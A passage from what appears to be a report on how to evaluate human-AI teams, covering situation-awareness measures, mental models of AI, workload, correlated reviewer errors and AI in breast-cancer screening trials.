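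The cause of the link is also unclear because the study was observational. The ventilator may have prompted clinicians to speak up, or a clinician who already doubted the diagnosis might have checked it for evidence before objecting. Skilled clinicians may also be better at both reading a ventilator and treating the patient. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly varying whether the ventilator's data are available, or what they show.

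Another difficulty is that coders counted speaking up when someone contradicted a teammate after getting information from the AI or a colleague, so the definition already included part of the sequence being tested. That can't easily explain why the AI and colleagues had opposite results, since the rule covered both. The negative values for colleagues may arise because a question to a colleague often leads to an answer or another question, which leaves less room for an objection as the very next event. If so, they wouldn't mean that asking colleagues discourages people from speaking up.

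Bienefeld and colleagues also coded glances at ordinary monitors, but in their hypotheses they compared the AI only with people. If clinicians spoke up just as often after reading a heart monitor, the effect would come from having data to point to rather than from anything special about the AI. The researchers warn that people might "hide behind the technology" and stop voicing doubts that no machine supports. An evaluator can watch for this by recording whether each objection cites the AI, then checking whether objections that don't cite it become rarer after the AI is introduced.

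### Medical students with a chatbot

A small Finnish trial suggests that an AI can also make a team talk less. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) randomly assigned eight teams of final-year students to work with or without a chatbot. The 41 students worked through 18 trauma scenarios, which combined video clips, questions and practical tasks on mannequins. A facilitator rated each team's collaboration from 1 to 5, based on whether several members spoke, took turns and made decisions together.

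The four teams without the chatbot all scored 5, while the four with it scored 3, 3, 4 and 5. Gustafsson and colleagues report a p-value of .08, which isn't significant. An exact test, which is better suited to so few teams, gives .14. The facilitators noted that students with the chatbot often turned to the laptop or silently read its output when they would otherwise have discussed the case. Average response times were similar in the two groups, probably because students with the chatbot spent time reading instead of talking.

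The facilitators could see which teams had a laptop and may have expected it to disrupt those teams. The scale was also simple and unvalidated, and it gave higher scores for talking, so a team that quietly found the right answer on the screen would have scored badly even if its silence did no harm.

In this trial, though, the quieter teams were not more accurate. Averaged over the 18 scenarios, teams with the chatbot were right 83% of the time and teams without it 93% (p = .06). All four chatbot teams got the same three scenarios wrong. The chatbot may have misled them all in the same way, but the researchers kept no record of the questions or answers. Saving a log would have taken almost no effort, and they could have used it to check whether the teams had copied the chatbot's mistakes or made their own.

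The students used ChatGPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, and wrote to it in Finnish without any training in its use. They said its answers were vague and inaccurate. A current model would probably answer better, which might improve accuracy without restoring the discussion. Students may even discuss a case less if they expect the chatbot to be right.

These results don't contradict the Swiss study. The intensive-care staff had worked with their ventilator for almost three years on average, and it displayed data about their patient. The students had to stop and type a question to get general medical information. Coding the students' behaviour would have made the two studies easier to compare, because it could have shown whether a glance at the laptop usually led to silence, a suggestion or an objection.

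### What the teamwork scales leave out

Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, argue that ANTS, OTAS and TEAM are no longer sufficient because they were designed for all-human teams. They say these scales don't measure whether people trust the AI to the right degree, get useful information from it or make good decisions about overriding it. They give the example of a brain surgery team whose AI suggests a course of action that some members oppose. A rater using an existing scale could give this team high marks for calm leadership and clear communication even if the team overrode good advice.

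Their article presents an argument but doesn't test the scales. The older scales still measure something important, because an AI can change how people treat one another. An observer doesn't need an item about AI to notice that students have stopped talking. Replacing the old items would also prevent researchers from comparing a team's scores before and after it starts working with an AI.

Shaikh and Eppich wrote in October 2026 that the assessment tools needed for such training did not yet exist, and called for new validated instruments. Evaluators can fill part of this gap with existing measures. For example, the ratios of appropriate reliance measure how well people decide when to override an AI. Bienefeld and colleagues took an existing coding scheme for how teams share knowledge and added a code for consulting the AI, which two coders applied with high agreement.

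That code records only that someone looked at the AI. To measure whether they looked for the right thing, an evaluator can give the AI information that the team needs and nobody else has, such as a drug allergy buried in an old record. The coder then notes whether anyone asks for it, how long they take to ask and whether they tell the rest of the team. If the AI mentions the allergy without being asked, the coder notes when it does so and whether anyone responds.

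## Measuring what team members know and expect

A coder can note that a nurse asked about a drug allergy, but not whether the rest of the team took in the answer. Evaluators check this by asking team members questions with known answers. Many of these questions test situation awareness, which the National Academies committee describes at three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. An air traffic controller might perceive that two aircraft are at the same height, comprehend that their routes cross, and project that they will come too close in four minutes.

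Other questions test a person's mental model of the AI, or working idea of how it behaves. A controller can know the position of every aircraft and still be surprised by what the AI does next.

### Stopping a simulation to ask questions

Evaluators have tested Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) far more than any other method. To use it, they freeze a simulation at moments participants can't predict, blank the screens and ask each person about the situation from memory. A drone operator might have to say which drones are low on battery (perception), which of those can still finish their task (comprehension) and which will have to turn back first (projection). The simulator logs the true state, so evaluators can mark the answers against it and restart the task.

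For an answer such as an altitude, evaluators decide beforehand how close it has to be. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes an interface for supervising drone fleets, gives a formula for questions with several right answers:

Score = items correctly named ÷ all items that are named, true or both

If drones 1, 2, 3 and 4 are low on battery and the operator names 1, 2, 3 and 7, three answers are correct and five drones appear on at least one list, so the score is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. An operator who named all ten drones in the fleet would score 0.4. *FleetScape* scores projection differently, giving a point if the operator's forecast fits the reason offered for it. A well-argued forecast can still be wrong, so it would be better to check it by running a copy of the simulation forward.

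*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. It recommends freezing each scenario at least two or three times to ask participants questions. The freezes should come at random times but three to six minutes apart, with none in the first three minutes. Each should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Participants need three to five practice runs beforehand.

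Evaluators should also keep the scores for the three levels separate. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) added them into one score out of 30 for people supervising ground robots. With that method, someone who got five questions right at each level would score 15, and so would someone who got all ten right on perception, five on comprehension and none on projection, the level that covers what the robots will do next.

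SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the method properly. However, these figures come from reviews by Endsley, who developed SAGAT, and Moens and colleagues note that published studies may use better questions than evaluators write in practice. The questions can also act as hints, since an operator who is asked about fuel learns that fuel matters.

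Evaluators can pause an exercise, but not a real operation. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a questionnaire appeared on the screens of a military command staff twice a day during training. The researchers had to know the planned events in advance to write suitable questions.

### Asking questions during the work

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions participants while the task is running and the displays are visible. As Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) explain in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, the participant first sees a prompt and presses a key when ready for a question. If a pilot takes six seconds to press the key and another three to answer correctly, the six seconds indicate workload and the three indicate awareness. Answer time is taken to indicate awareness because a pilot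 who is following the situation either knows the answer or knows where to look for it.

SPAM detected the expected differences in only 64% of studies. It worsened performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, whereas none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT. Participants can also put off a question until they are less busy, so SPAM may miss the moments when awareness is worst. It is still useful when evaluators can't stop the task.

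Questions and self-ratings can both miss lapses in awareness. In a US Army programme called SUMIT, expert observers saw participants miss threats that passed through a sensor's view and overlook a message that a friendly unit was under fire. According to Roth and colleagues, neither SPAM questions nor participants' ratings of their own awareness had picked up these lapses. Evaluators can plant such events in a scenario and record whether anyone responds.

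### Why self-ratings measure confidence

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is cheaper because participants rate themselves after the task. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) sets out its ten ratings in three groups. Three ratings cover the demands on attention, such as how complex the situation was. Four cover the supply of attention, such as concentration and spare capacity, and three cover understanding. Evaluators add up each group and calculate:

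SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a controller rates understanding at 15 and supply at 20, with and without an AI, but rates demand at 18 without the AI and 9 with it. The score rises from 15 − (18 − 20) = 17 to 15 − (9 − 20) = 26, although the controller's rating of understanding hasn't changed. An AI that makes work feel easier can therefore raise the score without improving awareness.

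The formula also doesn't compare the controller's beliefs with the facts. Someone who hasn't noticed an aircraft can't take it into account when rating their own awareness. Most studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between SART and tests with right answers. SART scores rise and fall with workload ratings, and people who have just succeeded at a task may rate their awareness too highly.

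*Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness*, a study without AI, illustrates the gap between confidence and knowledge. Only four of 40 nurses answered correctly in all four areas of the test, but 20 were very or extremely confident, so at least 16 of the confident nurses got something wrong. Self-ratings are worth collecting to compare with test results, because a confident person who is wrong is less likely to check.

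Awareness scores are only weakly related to performance. A meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which means awareness explained about 7% of the variation in performance. In reviews, Endsley rates SAGAT as a much better predictor, but critics say that filtering results by statistical significance may have inflated that estimate. Because a pilot can understand a situation and still choose the wrong response, or misunderstand it and still perform well, awareness scores are more useful for explaining a poor result than for predicting one.

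### Testing whether people can predict the AI

The most direct way to test a user's mental model of an AI is to pause just before the AI acts and ask the user what it will do. Evaluators can also ask whether the AI will get a case right, but they need to score these predictions separately for the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. One user predicts success every time, and another predicts 12 failures, six of them real. Both users are correct in 90 cases (6 + 84 for the second), although only the second has any idea where the AI fails.

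Roth and colleagues recommend including cases that are beyond the AI's abilities and asking users which situations it handles poorly, what information it takes into account and whether it ever surprised them. A related method, the Mental Model Matrix, covers how the system works, how it fails, how users work around its failures and which mistakes users tend to make. Evaluators must check the answers against test records. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), from a European aviation project, includes a shorter measure in which users rate six statements about their understanding of the AI. Like the understanding score in the TOAST questionnaire, these ratings measure only what users think they know.

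A correct prediction can also come from a wrong mental model. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a car that displayed the concepts behind its decisions, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle". On a private track, the car always stopped for a cyclist, so anyone who predicted that it would stop was right. But the display showed a probability of less than 1% that a cyclist was present. The researchers later found that the car's planner received no data about cyclists and that an emergency backup had been applying the brakes. The safety driver had noticed the low figure and begun switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. Evaluators should therefore ask people what they expect the AI to do and why.

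The researchers then showed recordings from the track to nine of the company's drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Participants chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed. Eight of the nine staff and 27 of the 30 others had better mental models after they saw the explanations. The researchers counted greater confidence in a correct belief as an improvement, so not all of these people had changed their minds. People whose mental models improved also tended to make better predictions.

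### Explanations and awareness

Kenny and colleagues also used SAGAT with 100 people who watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. One group saw the explanations and the other saw information about the car's motion. When the car's behaviour was surprising, the explanations raised perception scores by 1.29 standard deviations, comprehension by 1.00 and projection by 0.61. The explanations made no significant difference when the car's behaviour was unsurprising.

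The improvement was smallest for projection, which a driver needs most to intervene in time. Participants were also watching a screen with nothing else to do. On average, only 23% of the concepts the system detected in test data were present. Kenny and colleagues argue that mistaken labels are useful because they reveal what the planner is acting on. This is true only if drivers understand that a label describes the planner's interpretation and may be wrong about the road.

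Results from military command are less direct. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students, most of them in officer training, protected a simulated convoy with the help of three drones. An eye tracker followed each student's gaze. If the student didn't look at a critical change within three seconds, the system displayed a warning or a flashing box. Students performed significantly better with these cues, although 88% of them said they hadn't noticed any.

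The cues probably helped students perceive events, but the researchers measured performance and gaze, not what the students knew. Gaze is also hard to interpret. Students who looked longer and more often at the critical areas tended to perform worse, perhaps because they were struggling to make sense of what they saw. The aid followed simple rules, so the result doesn't show how well a more capable AI would direct attention.

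Showing more of an AI's reasoning doesn't always help. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that transparency tends to improve awareness, but that some designs increase mental effort or help with only some tasks. In *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, one of three displays gave drivers the best awareness in simple traffic, but awareness did not differ between the displays in moderately complex traffic. A display that works in simple traffic therefore also needs testing in more complex traffic.

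### Workload

Evaluators usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, participants rate six things from 0 to 100: the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. In the original version, participants also weight the six ratings by importance, but many evaluators take the unweighted average. For example, ratings of 70, 10, 60, 65, 55 and 40 average to a workload score of 50.

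If an AI reduces that score to 25, the operator may have more time to look around, or may have stopped following the situation because the AI is handling it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites research showing that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but also lowers awareness and makes people cope worse when the automation fails. SafeTeam describes an experiment in which airline pilots were more likely to think about unrelated things, instead of planning ahead, when they used higher levels of automation and had nothing to do with the system.

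Too much work can also reduce awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied people operating uncrewed vehicles to inspect a space station and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But for 30% of participants, awareness didn't correlate with either measure of workload, a rating or performance on a second task. Evaluators therefore need to measure awareness and workload separately.

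In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) gave 11 experienced controllers and 10 trainees an AI that proposed ways to keep aircraft apart. It displayed either just its solution or a heatmap of the good and bad routes it had considered. Recordings of brain activity indicated a lower workload with the heatmap in both groups. The controllers may have understood the traffic faster, or they may have found the proposal convincing and examined it less. An evaluator could help separate these explanations by hiding the screen and asking the controllers which aircraft would have come too close without the proposed change.

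### Shared awareness and shared mistakes

In a multi-person team, team awareness means the combined awareness of all the members, and shared awareness means the overlap between them. Evaluators can measure both by asking each member the same SAGAT questions separately. For example, a drone operator and a commander could each answer the same ten questions about a map that an AI has drawn.

| Answers | Questions | Agreement | Shared accuracy |
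|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Different answers | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 (80%) | 6 (60%) |

Reporting only the 80% would make the team look better informed than it is. The two wrong answers that both people gave may be the most dangerous, because neither person has a reason to question the other. An AI makes such shared errors more likely if everyone reads the same display. If the AI has put two enemy vehicles in the wrong place, the operator and the commander will agree on the same wrong locations.

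The operator and commander gave different answers to two questions. If the operator is right on one and neither is right on the other, someone on the team knows the answer to seven of the ten questions. The operator could have corrected the commander on the question only the operator got right, so the team has a communication problem. On the three questions both people got wrong, the team has no correct information to pass on. Evaluators should ask both people only about things they both need to know, since a commander may have no use for a drone's exact battery voltage.

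Putting information on a large screen doesn't guarantee shared awareness. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* (Mommers, Wulterkens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on screens without AI for resuscitation teams. The screens improved team performance but didn't consistently improve awareness. In some studies, awareness fell because people became fixated on or distracted by the screen.

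Evaluators can also test what a team knows without asking it questions. In the Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST) method, they introduce a problem, such as a broken radio link, and record who notices, who tells whom and what the team does about it. They compare these actions with what the situation required, counting suitable responses as hits and unsuitable ones as false alarms. This shows whether people use what they know, but a team that understands the problem can still fail because it lacks the skill or time to respond.

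### Shared mental models

Shared mental models concern how things work, including the AI, and change more slowly than awareness of a situation. SafeTeam recommends choosing a set of relevant questions and checking whether people can answer the same ones, whether their answers are compatible, and whether they agree. Suppose two soldiers are asked what a drone will do if it loses contact. If one says it climbs and the other says it returns to base, their answers differ but are compatible, because the drone could do both. If one says it returns to base and the other says it lands immediately, their answers are incompatible, and they would search for the drone in different places.

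In another method, each person rates how closely pairs of concepts are related, such as a drone's speed and the quality of its pictures. Software turns each person's ratings into a network and calculates how similar the networks are. As with awareness, team members may agree and still be wrong, so evaluators need to compare their answers with test records or with experts' networks. They should also repeat the ratings after the system's software is updated, because team members may still share a view of how the old version behaved.

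### Knowing who knows what

Transactive memory is a team's shared knowledge of which person or system to consult about what, so that members don't all need to know everything. A common questionnaire, which Kyle Lewis published in 2003, has 15 statements on whether members have specialised knowledge, trust one another's knowledge and coordinate well. These are again self-ratings, and members may feel that they coordinate well even when they are asking the wrong person.

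An evaluator can give each team member a list of topics, ask where they would go for information on each, and mark the answers right or wrong. To do this, the evaluator finds out beforehand which people have the information and what data the AI can access. Suppose a nurse names a correct source for six of eight topics, a score of 75%. For the other two, the patient's allergies and current medicines, the nurse names the AI, which cannot access the family doctor's records. If the AI reports that it found no allergies, the nurse might take that to mean the patient has none.

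The evaluator should score each member's answers and count the topics that every member got right, because a team can agree on a source that doesn't have the answer. Members who can name the right sources may still not use them under pressure, so evaluators also need to observe the team, as in the intensive-care study in which coders recorded when clinicians consulted the ventilator and when they asked a colleague.

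### What an AI knows about its teammates

Researchers also apply the term "situation awareness" to AI, which needn't imply that the machine experiences anything. *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) compared a system with human controllers in en-route air traffic control. An evaluator can test whether such a system has accurate information, draws the right conclusions and acts on them.

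Controllers can judge some of this directly if the AI displays which information it rates as important. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while watching two AI agents manage simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. A controller pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". Hawk had the right data but overestimated its importance, which is a failure of comprehension.

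Awareness of teammates is harder to test because the correct answers depend partly on what a teammate knows. Evaluators can test it with SAGAT by freezing the exercise, asking the commander ten questions, and asking the AI which of them the commander can answer. If the AI predicts nine correct answers and the commander gives six, it has overestimated what the commander knows and may fail to pass on important information. Evaluators can question a copy of the AI so that the questions don't influence how the original behaves when the exercise resumes.

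A language model may answer these questions well but fail to use the answers when it acts, so evaluators need to test its behaviour too. They can run the same scenario twice, once with a pilot who has time to spare and once with a pilot dealing with an engine warning. If the AI sends just as many routine messages in both, it either hasn't detected that the pilot is busy or doesn't adjust to it.

The eye-tracking aid that Jei and colleagues tested had a very simple form of this awareness. It used gaze to estimate whether the commander had seen an event, and stayed silent if so. But a commander can look at a warning without taking it in, and the aid would still treat the commander as informed.

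## Measuring how the team reaches decisions

A team can make a bad decision even when all its members understand the situation. A junior nurse may know the right answer but keep quiet, or a senior doctor may decide before anyone else has seen the AI's advice. Evaluators therefore need to record how a team uses what its members know to decide what to do.

In medicine, "shared decision-making" has two meanings, and each needs its own measures. It can mean staff deciding together, as when radiologists discuss whether to call a woman back after a mammogram, or a clinician and a patient choosing a treatment based on the evidence and the patient's preferences. A hospital can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, five specialists might debate a case thoroughly and agree on surgery without anyone asking the patient.

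### Deciding with a patient

Observers can rate a consultation with OPTION-12, a 12-item scale of how far the clinician involves the patient, for example by listing the options or exploring the patient's worries. They score each item from 0 (not observed) to 4 (a very high standard), for a total between 0 and 48. The score doesn't measure whether the chosen treatment was right.

Herschbach, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making*, had 58 medical students and physicians discuss treatment by text chat with an AI playing a patient. One of the two simulated patients was a 62-year-old craftsman with prostate cancer who "just wants the thing out". A doctor who agreed to operate at once would please this patient but score badly, because the patient would not have heard the alternatives. Students averaged 28.7 points and physicians 22.8.

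A language model and a human expert both scored the conversations. Their totals agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the model's scores were systematically higher. If people score a hospital's consultations before it introduces an AI and a language model scores them afterwards, the model's higher scores could be mistaken for an improvement.

The study concerns training and scoring, so it can't show what happens when a doctor brings an AI's recommendation to a real patient. After one training session, participants were slightly less confident about sharing information and power with patients.

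In a real consultation, an AI could help by reminding the doctor of an option, or do harm by ranking one treatment so far above the rest that the doctor mentions no others. To find out which happens, evaluators could randomly assign whether doctors have the AI and compare OPTION-12 scores. They should also log every option on the doctor's screen and note which ones the patient heard about. A low score has a different cause when the doctor describes only one of four treatments the AI displayed than when the doctor knew of only one.

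### What to record when staff decide together

When several staff members have a say, the final decision shows little about how they reached it. The table lists what evaluators can record.

| What to record | How to record it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the AI's output, and when | Screen logs with times | Whether people formed an opinion before seeing the advice |
| Who may accept or reject it | The written rules, compared with what people do | Whether one person can discard advice that the others never see |
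| Time to decide | Minutes from the start of the task to the final choice | Whether discussion uses up the time the AI saves |
| Options considered | Options that someone discusses, not just those on the screen | Whether the AI's first suggestion ended the search |
| Dissent | Private answers before the discussion, and objections during it | Disagreement hidden by the final decision |
| Overrides | Each rejection of the AI's advice, checked against the outcome | Whether the team was right to reject it |

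Suppose three of four clinicians doubt an AI's diagnosis, but each assumes the others accept it. The team follows the AI, and a recording of the discussion contains no objection. Only asking each clinician privately would distinguish this team from one that agreed.

Overrides are the hardest to score because the outcome may take years to appear. If a team rejects an AI's warning and sends a patient home, nobody knows that day whether the team was right. Evaluators should also check the advice that the team accepted, as they would when evaluating one person.

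### Why a second reviewer may add little protection

Organisations often guard against an AI's mistakes by having two people check its work. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the AI's errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the errors. If they always miss the same errors, together they still miss 20%, and the second reviewer adds no protection.

Most pairs of reviewers will fall somewhere in between. If both have the same miss rate, the general formula is:

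Share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With m = 0.20 and r = 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%, of the AI's errors. Out of 1,000 errors, both would miss 120, three times the 40 expected if their misses were independent.

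Reviewers can miss the same error because it is hard for anyone to spot, or because an AI gave them all the same wrong hint. They can also influence each other, particularly if one sees the other's verdict before doing their own review.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists examined mammograms from 220 women after seeing marks made by either another radiologist or an AI. In 52 of the 1,760 double readings, the first reader had missed a cancer. Other radiologists in the study, reading alone, missed about 16% of cancers. At that rate, independent second readers would have missed about eight of the 52, but the actual second readers missed 32. Some of these cancers were probably hard to see, and the absence of a mark may also have discouraged a careful search. The data can't separate the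 two causes.

The second readers corrected many of the AI's mistakes. When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI as if it came from a colleague. Radiologists weren't necessarily more sceptical of the AI, since half the time they didn't know whose marks they were seeing. Some of the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses.

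Telling second readers whether the first reader was a person or an AI increased their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers could remove.

### Groups with a misleading AI

If one wrong hint reaches everyone, adding more people may not help much. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* with 17 people who watched a drone's view of the ground in virtual reality. Visibility was poor, and participants had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. An AI coloured the aiming mark red for a target and blue for anything else. One version of the AI was faster but less accurate than the other.

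Each participant worked alone. The researchers then combined their answers into simulated groups of up to eight, using response times to weight the votes. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: individuals | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| AI right: groups of eight | 99.0% | 100% |
| AI wrong: individuals | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| AI wrong: groups of eight | 74.1% | 100% |

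Baker and colleagues conclude that people complied with the fast AI by reflex, so their errors coincided and larger groups gained less. They suggest that the slow AI gave people time to form their own view, which made them hesitate when the AI contradicted it. This is plausible, but these figures don't establish it, because the fast-AI groups started from lower individual accuracy, which could explain at least part of their worse result. If eight people make independent errors and have equal votes, the majority is right about 73% of the time when each person is right 61.1% of the time, but only about half the time when each is right 50.2% of the time. Both simulated groups did much better than this, perhaps because of the weighting or because some participants were consistently better than others.

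Researchers would measure correlated error directly by counting how often two participants were wrong about the same object and comparing this with the number expected from their individual error rates. They would also need to vary the AI's speed while keeping its accuracy the same. Baker and colleagues cite more than 11.7 million simulated decisions as a source of statistical confidence, but all came from the same 17 people.

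The larger limitation is that members of these groups could not talk to each other. In a real crew, one person who notices that the AI is wrong might persuade the others, or might defer to them. The researchers argue that their simulation suits remote operators who contribute to a joint result without direct contact. For a crew in one room, it shows what happens when the team votes without discussion.

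### Two readers, an AI and a consensus meeting

Breast screening is a good place to study joint decisions because they are routine there. In Europe, two people normally read each mammogram. Many programmes send disagreements or difficult cases to colleagues for a joint decision on whether to recall the woman for further tests. This step is called consensus or arbitration.

Researchers have placed AI at different points in the reading of mammograms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swedish trial in which AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports a British study in which AI replaced one of two readers. *AI software as a third reader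 in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a German study that kept both human readers and added AI.

| Study | When people see the AI's result | Who makes the joint decision | Joint decisions without AI | Joint decisions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernström and colleagues | During the first reading | Two radiologists | 1,958 | 2,023 |
| Warren and colleagues | At arbitration | Two readers | 3,449 | 5,283 |
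| Lehnen and colleagues | At the consensus meeting | Two readers and a programme director | 1,403 | 2,264 |

An AI that counts as a separate reader of mammograms creates new disagreements that people have to resolve. In Britain, the increase in arbitrations depended on local rules. They rose by 142% at a centre that arbitrated only disagreements, but by 22% at one that already reviewed every recall. The AI halved the number of ordinary readings of the mammograms it could process. If an arbitration takes as long as five readings, as the researchers assumed, their counts imply that total work fell by about a third at each centre.

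In Germany, the AI added 861 cases to the consensus meetings and led to ten more cancer diagnoses, so staff discussed about 86 extra cases for each extra cancer. They also recalled 149 more women. Hiding the AI's results during the first reading protected the radiologists' independence but made the meetings longer.

### What the Swedish trial measured

In the Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each of the 7% that scored 10, and almost all the others had one reader.

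Readers saw the score from the start but turned on the AI's marks around suspicious areas only after they had read the images themselves. The researchers hoped the score would lead readers to miss fewer cancers in high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms about low-risk ones. Readers could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

Radiologists could reject the AI's assessment and often did. The researchers had told them to recall women in the highest-risk group, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI put 655 mammograms in that group, and the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women.

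*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the trial's main result, which concerns interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group. The table combines these numbers with the other results.

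| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Mammogram readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI met this criterion. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

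The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening, some might never have harmed the patient, and chance may account for others. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are a particular concern for overtreatment, so needless diagnoses probably don't explain most of the difference.

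### What the Swedish trial left unmeasured

MASAI is strong evidence about a whole way of working, but weaker evidence about how its parts interact. The researchers simultaneously changed the number of readers, displayed risk scores, added marks and gave an instruction on when to recall. They had no group in which the AI decided alone, so they couldn't test for complementarity. They also had no group with one reader and no AI, which would have shown how much of the result depended on the AI.

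In their 2025 paper, Hernström and colleagues counted consensus meetings but didn't report how long they lasted, how often the two radiologists disagreed or whether the AI's score changed anyone's mind. They also didn't report how many of the roughly 400 highest-risk women whom radiologists chose not to recall had cancer, so readers can't tell how often the radiologists were right to override the AI.

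The radiologists also knew which group each mammogram belonged to, so they may have worked differently with the AI than without it. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to choose the group. Cancer detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the AI better or come to trust it more, but the trial did not record either change. The researchers also acknowledged that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

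### Checking whether overrides were right

Warren and colleagues could check whether readers were right to overrule the AI because they used old mammograms and already knew what had happened to the women over the following 39 months. Pairs of readers arbitrated the cases, with no effect on the women's care. The pairs overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had wrongly flagged a healthy woman. They also overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it.

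By these numbers, 96% of the overrides were right, mostly because few women have cancer. Separating the cancers found at the original screening from those found later is more informative. The AI had flagged about 332 of the cancers found at the original screening, and the pairs dismissed 13 of those flags (4%). It had also flagged about 105 of the 371 later cancers, and the pairs dismissed 80 of those flags (76%), close to the 74% of false alarms they dismissed. For cancers that the original readers had missed, the pairs were therefore no better than chance at telling the AI's correct flags from its false alarms.

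Most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early disappeared during arbitration. Before arbitration, one reader plus the AI had flagged 32.4% of later interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%.

The readers often had good reasons to reject the AI's advice. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the wrongly overruled cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. The AI's conclusion was correct in those 36 cases, but a reader who examined the marked area would have found no cancer there. Readers could also compare the images with earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't use. An evaluator should therefore record whether a team rejected the AI's conclusion or the evidence for it.

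The German study couldn't detect when a consensus meeting wrongly dismissed an AI's warning of cancer. Lehnen and colleagues counted a case as negative if the meeting recommended no further tests, so the missed cancer would not appear in the results. The reported 100% sensitivity for two readers plus AI follows from this definition and doesn't mean that the team found every cancer.

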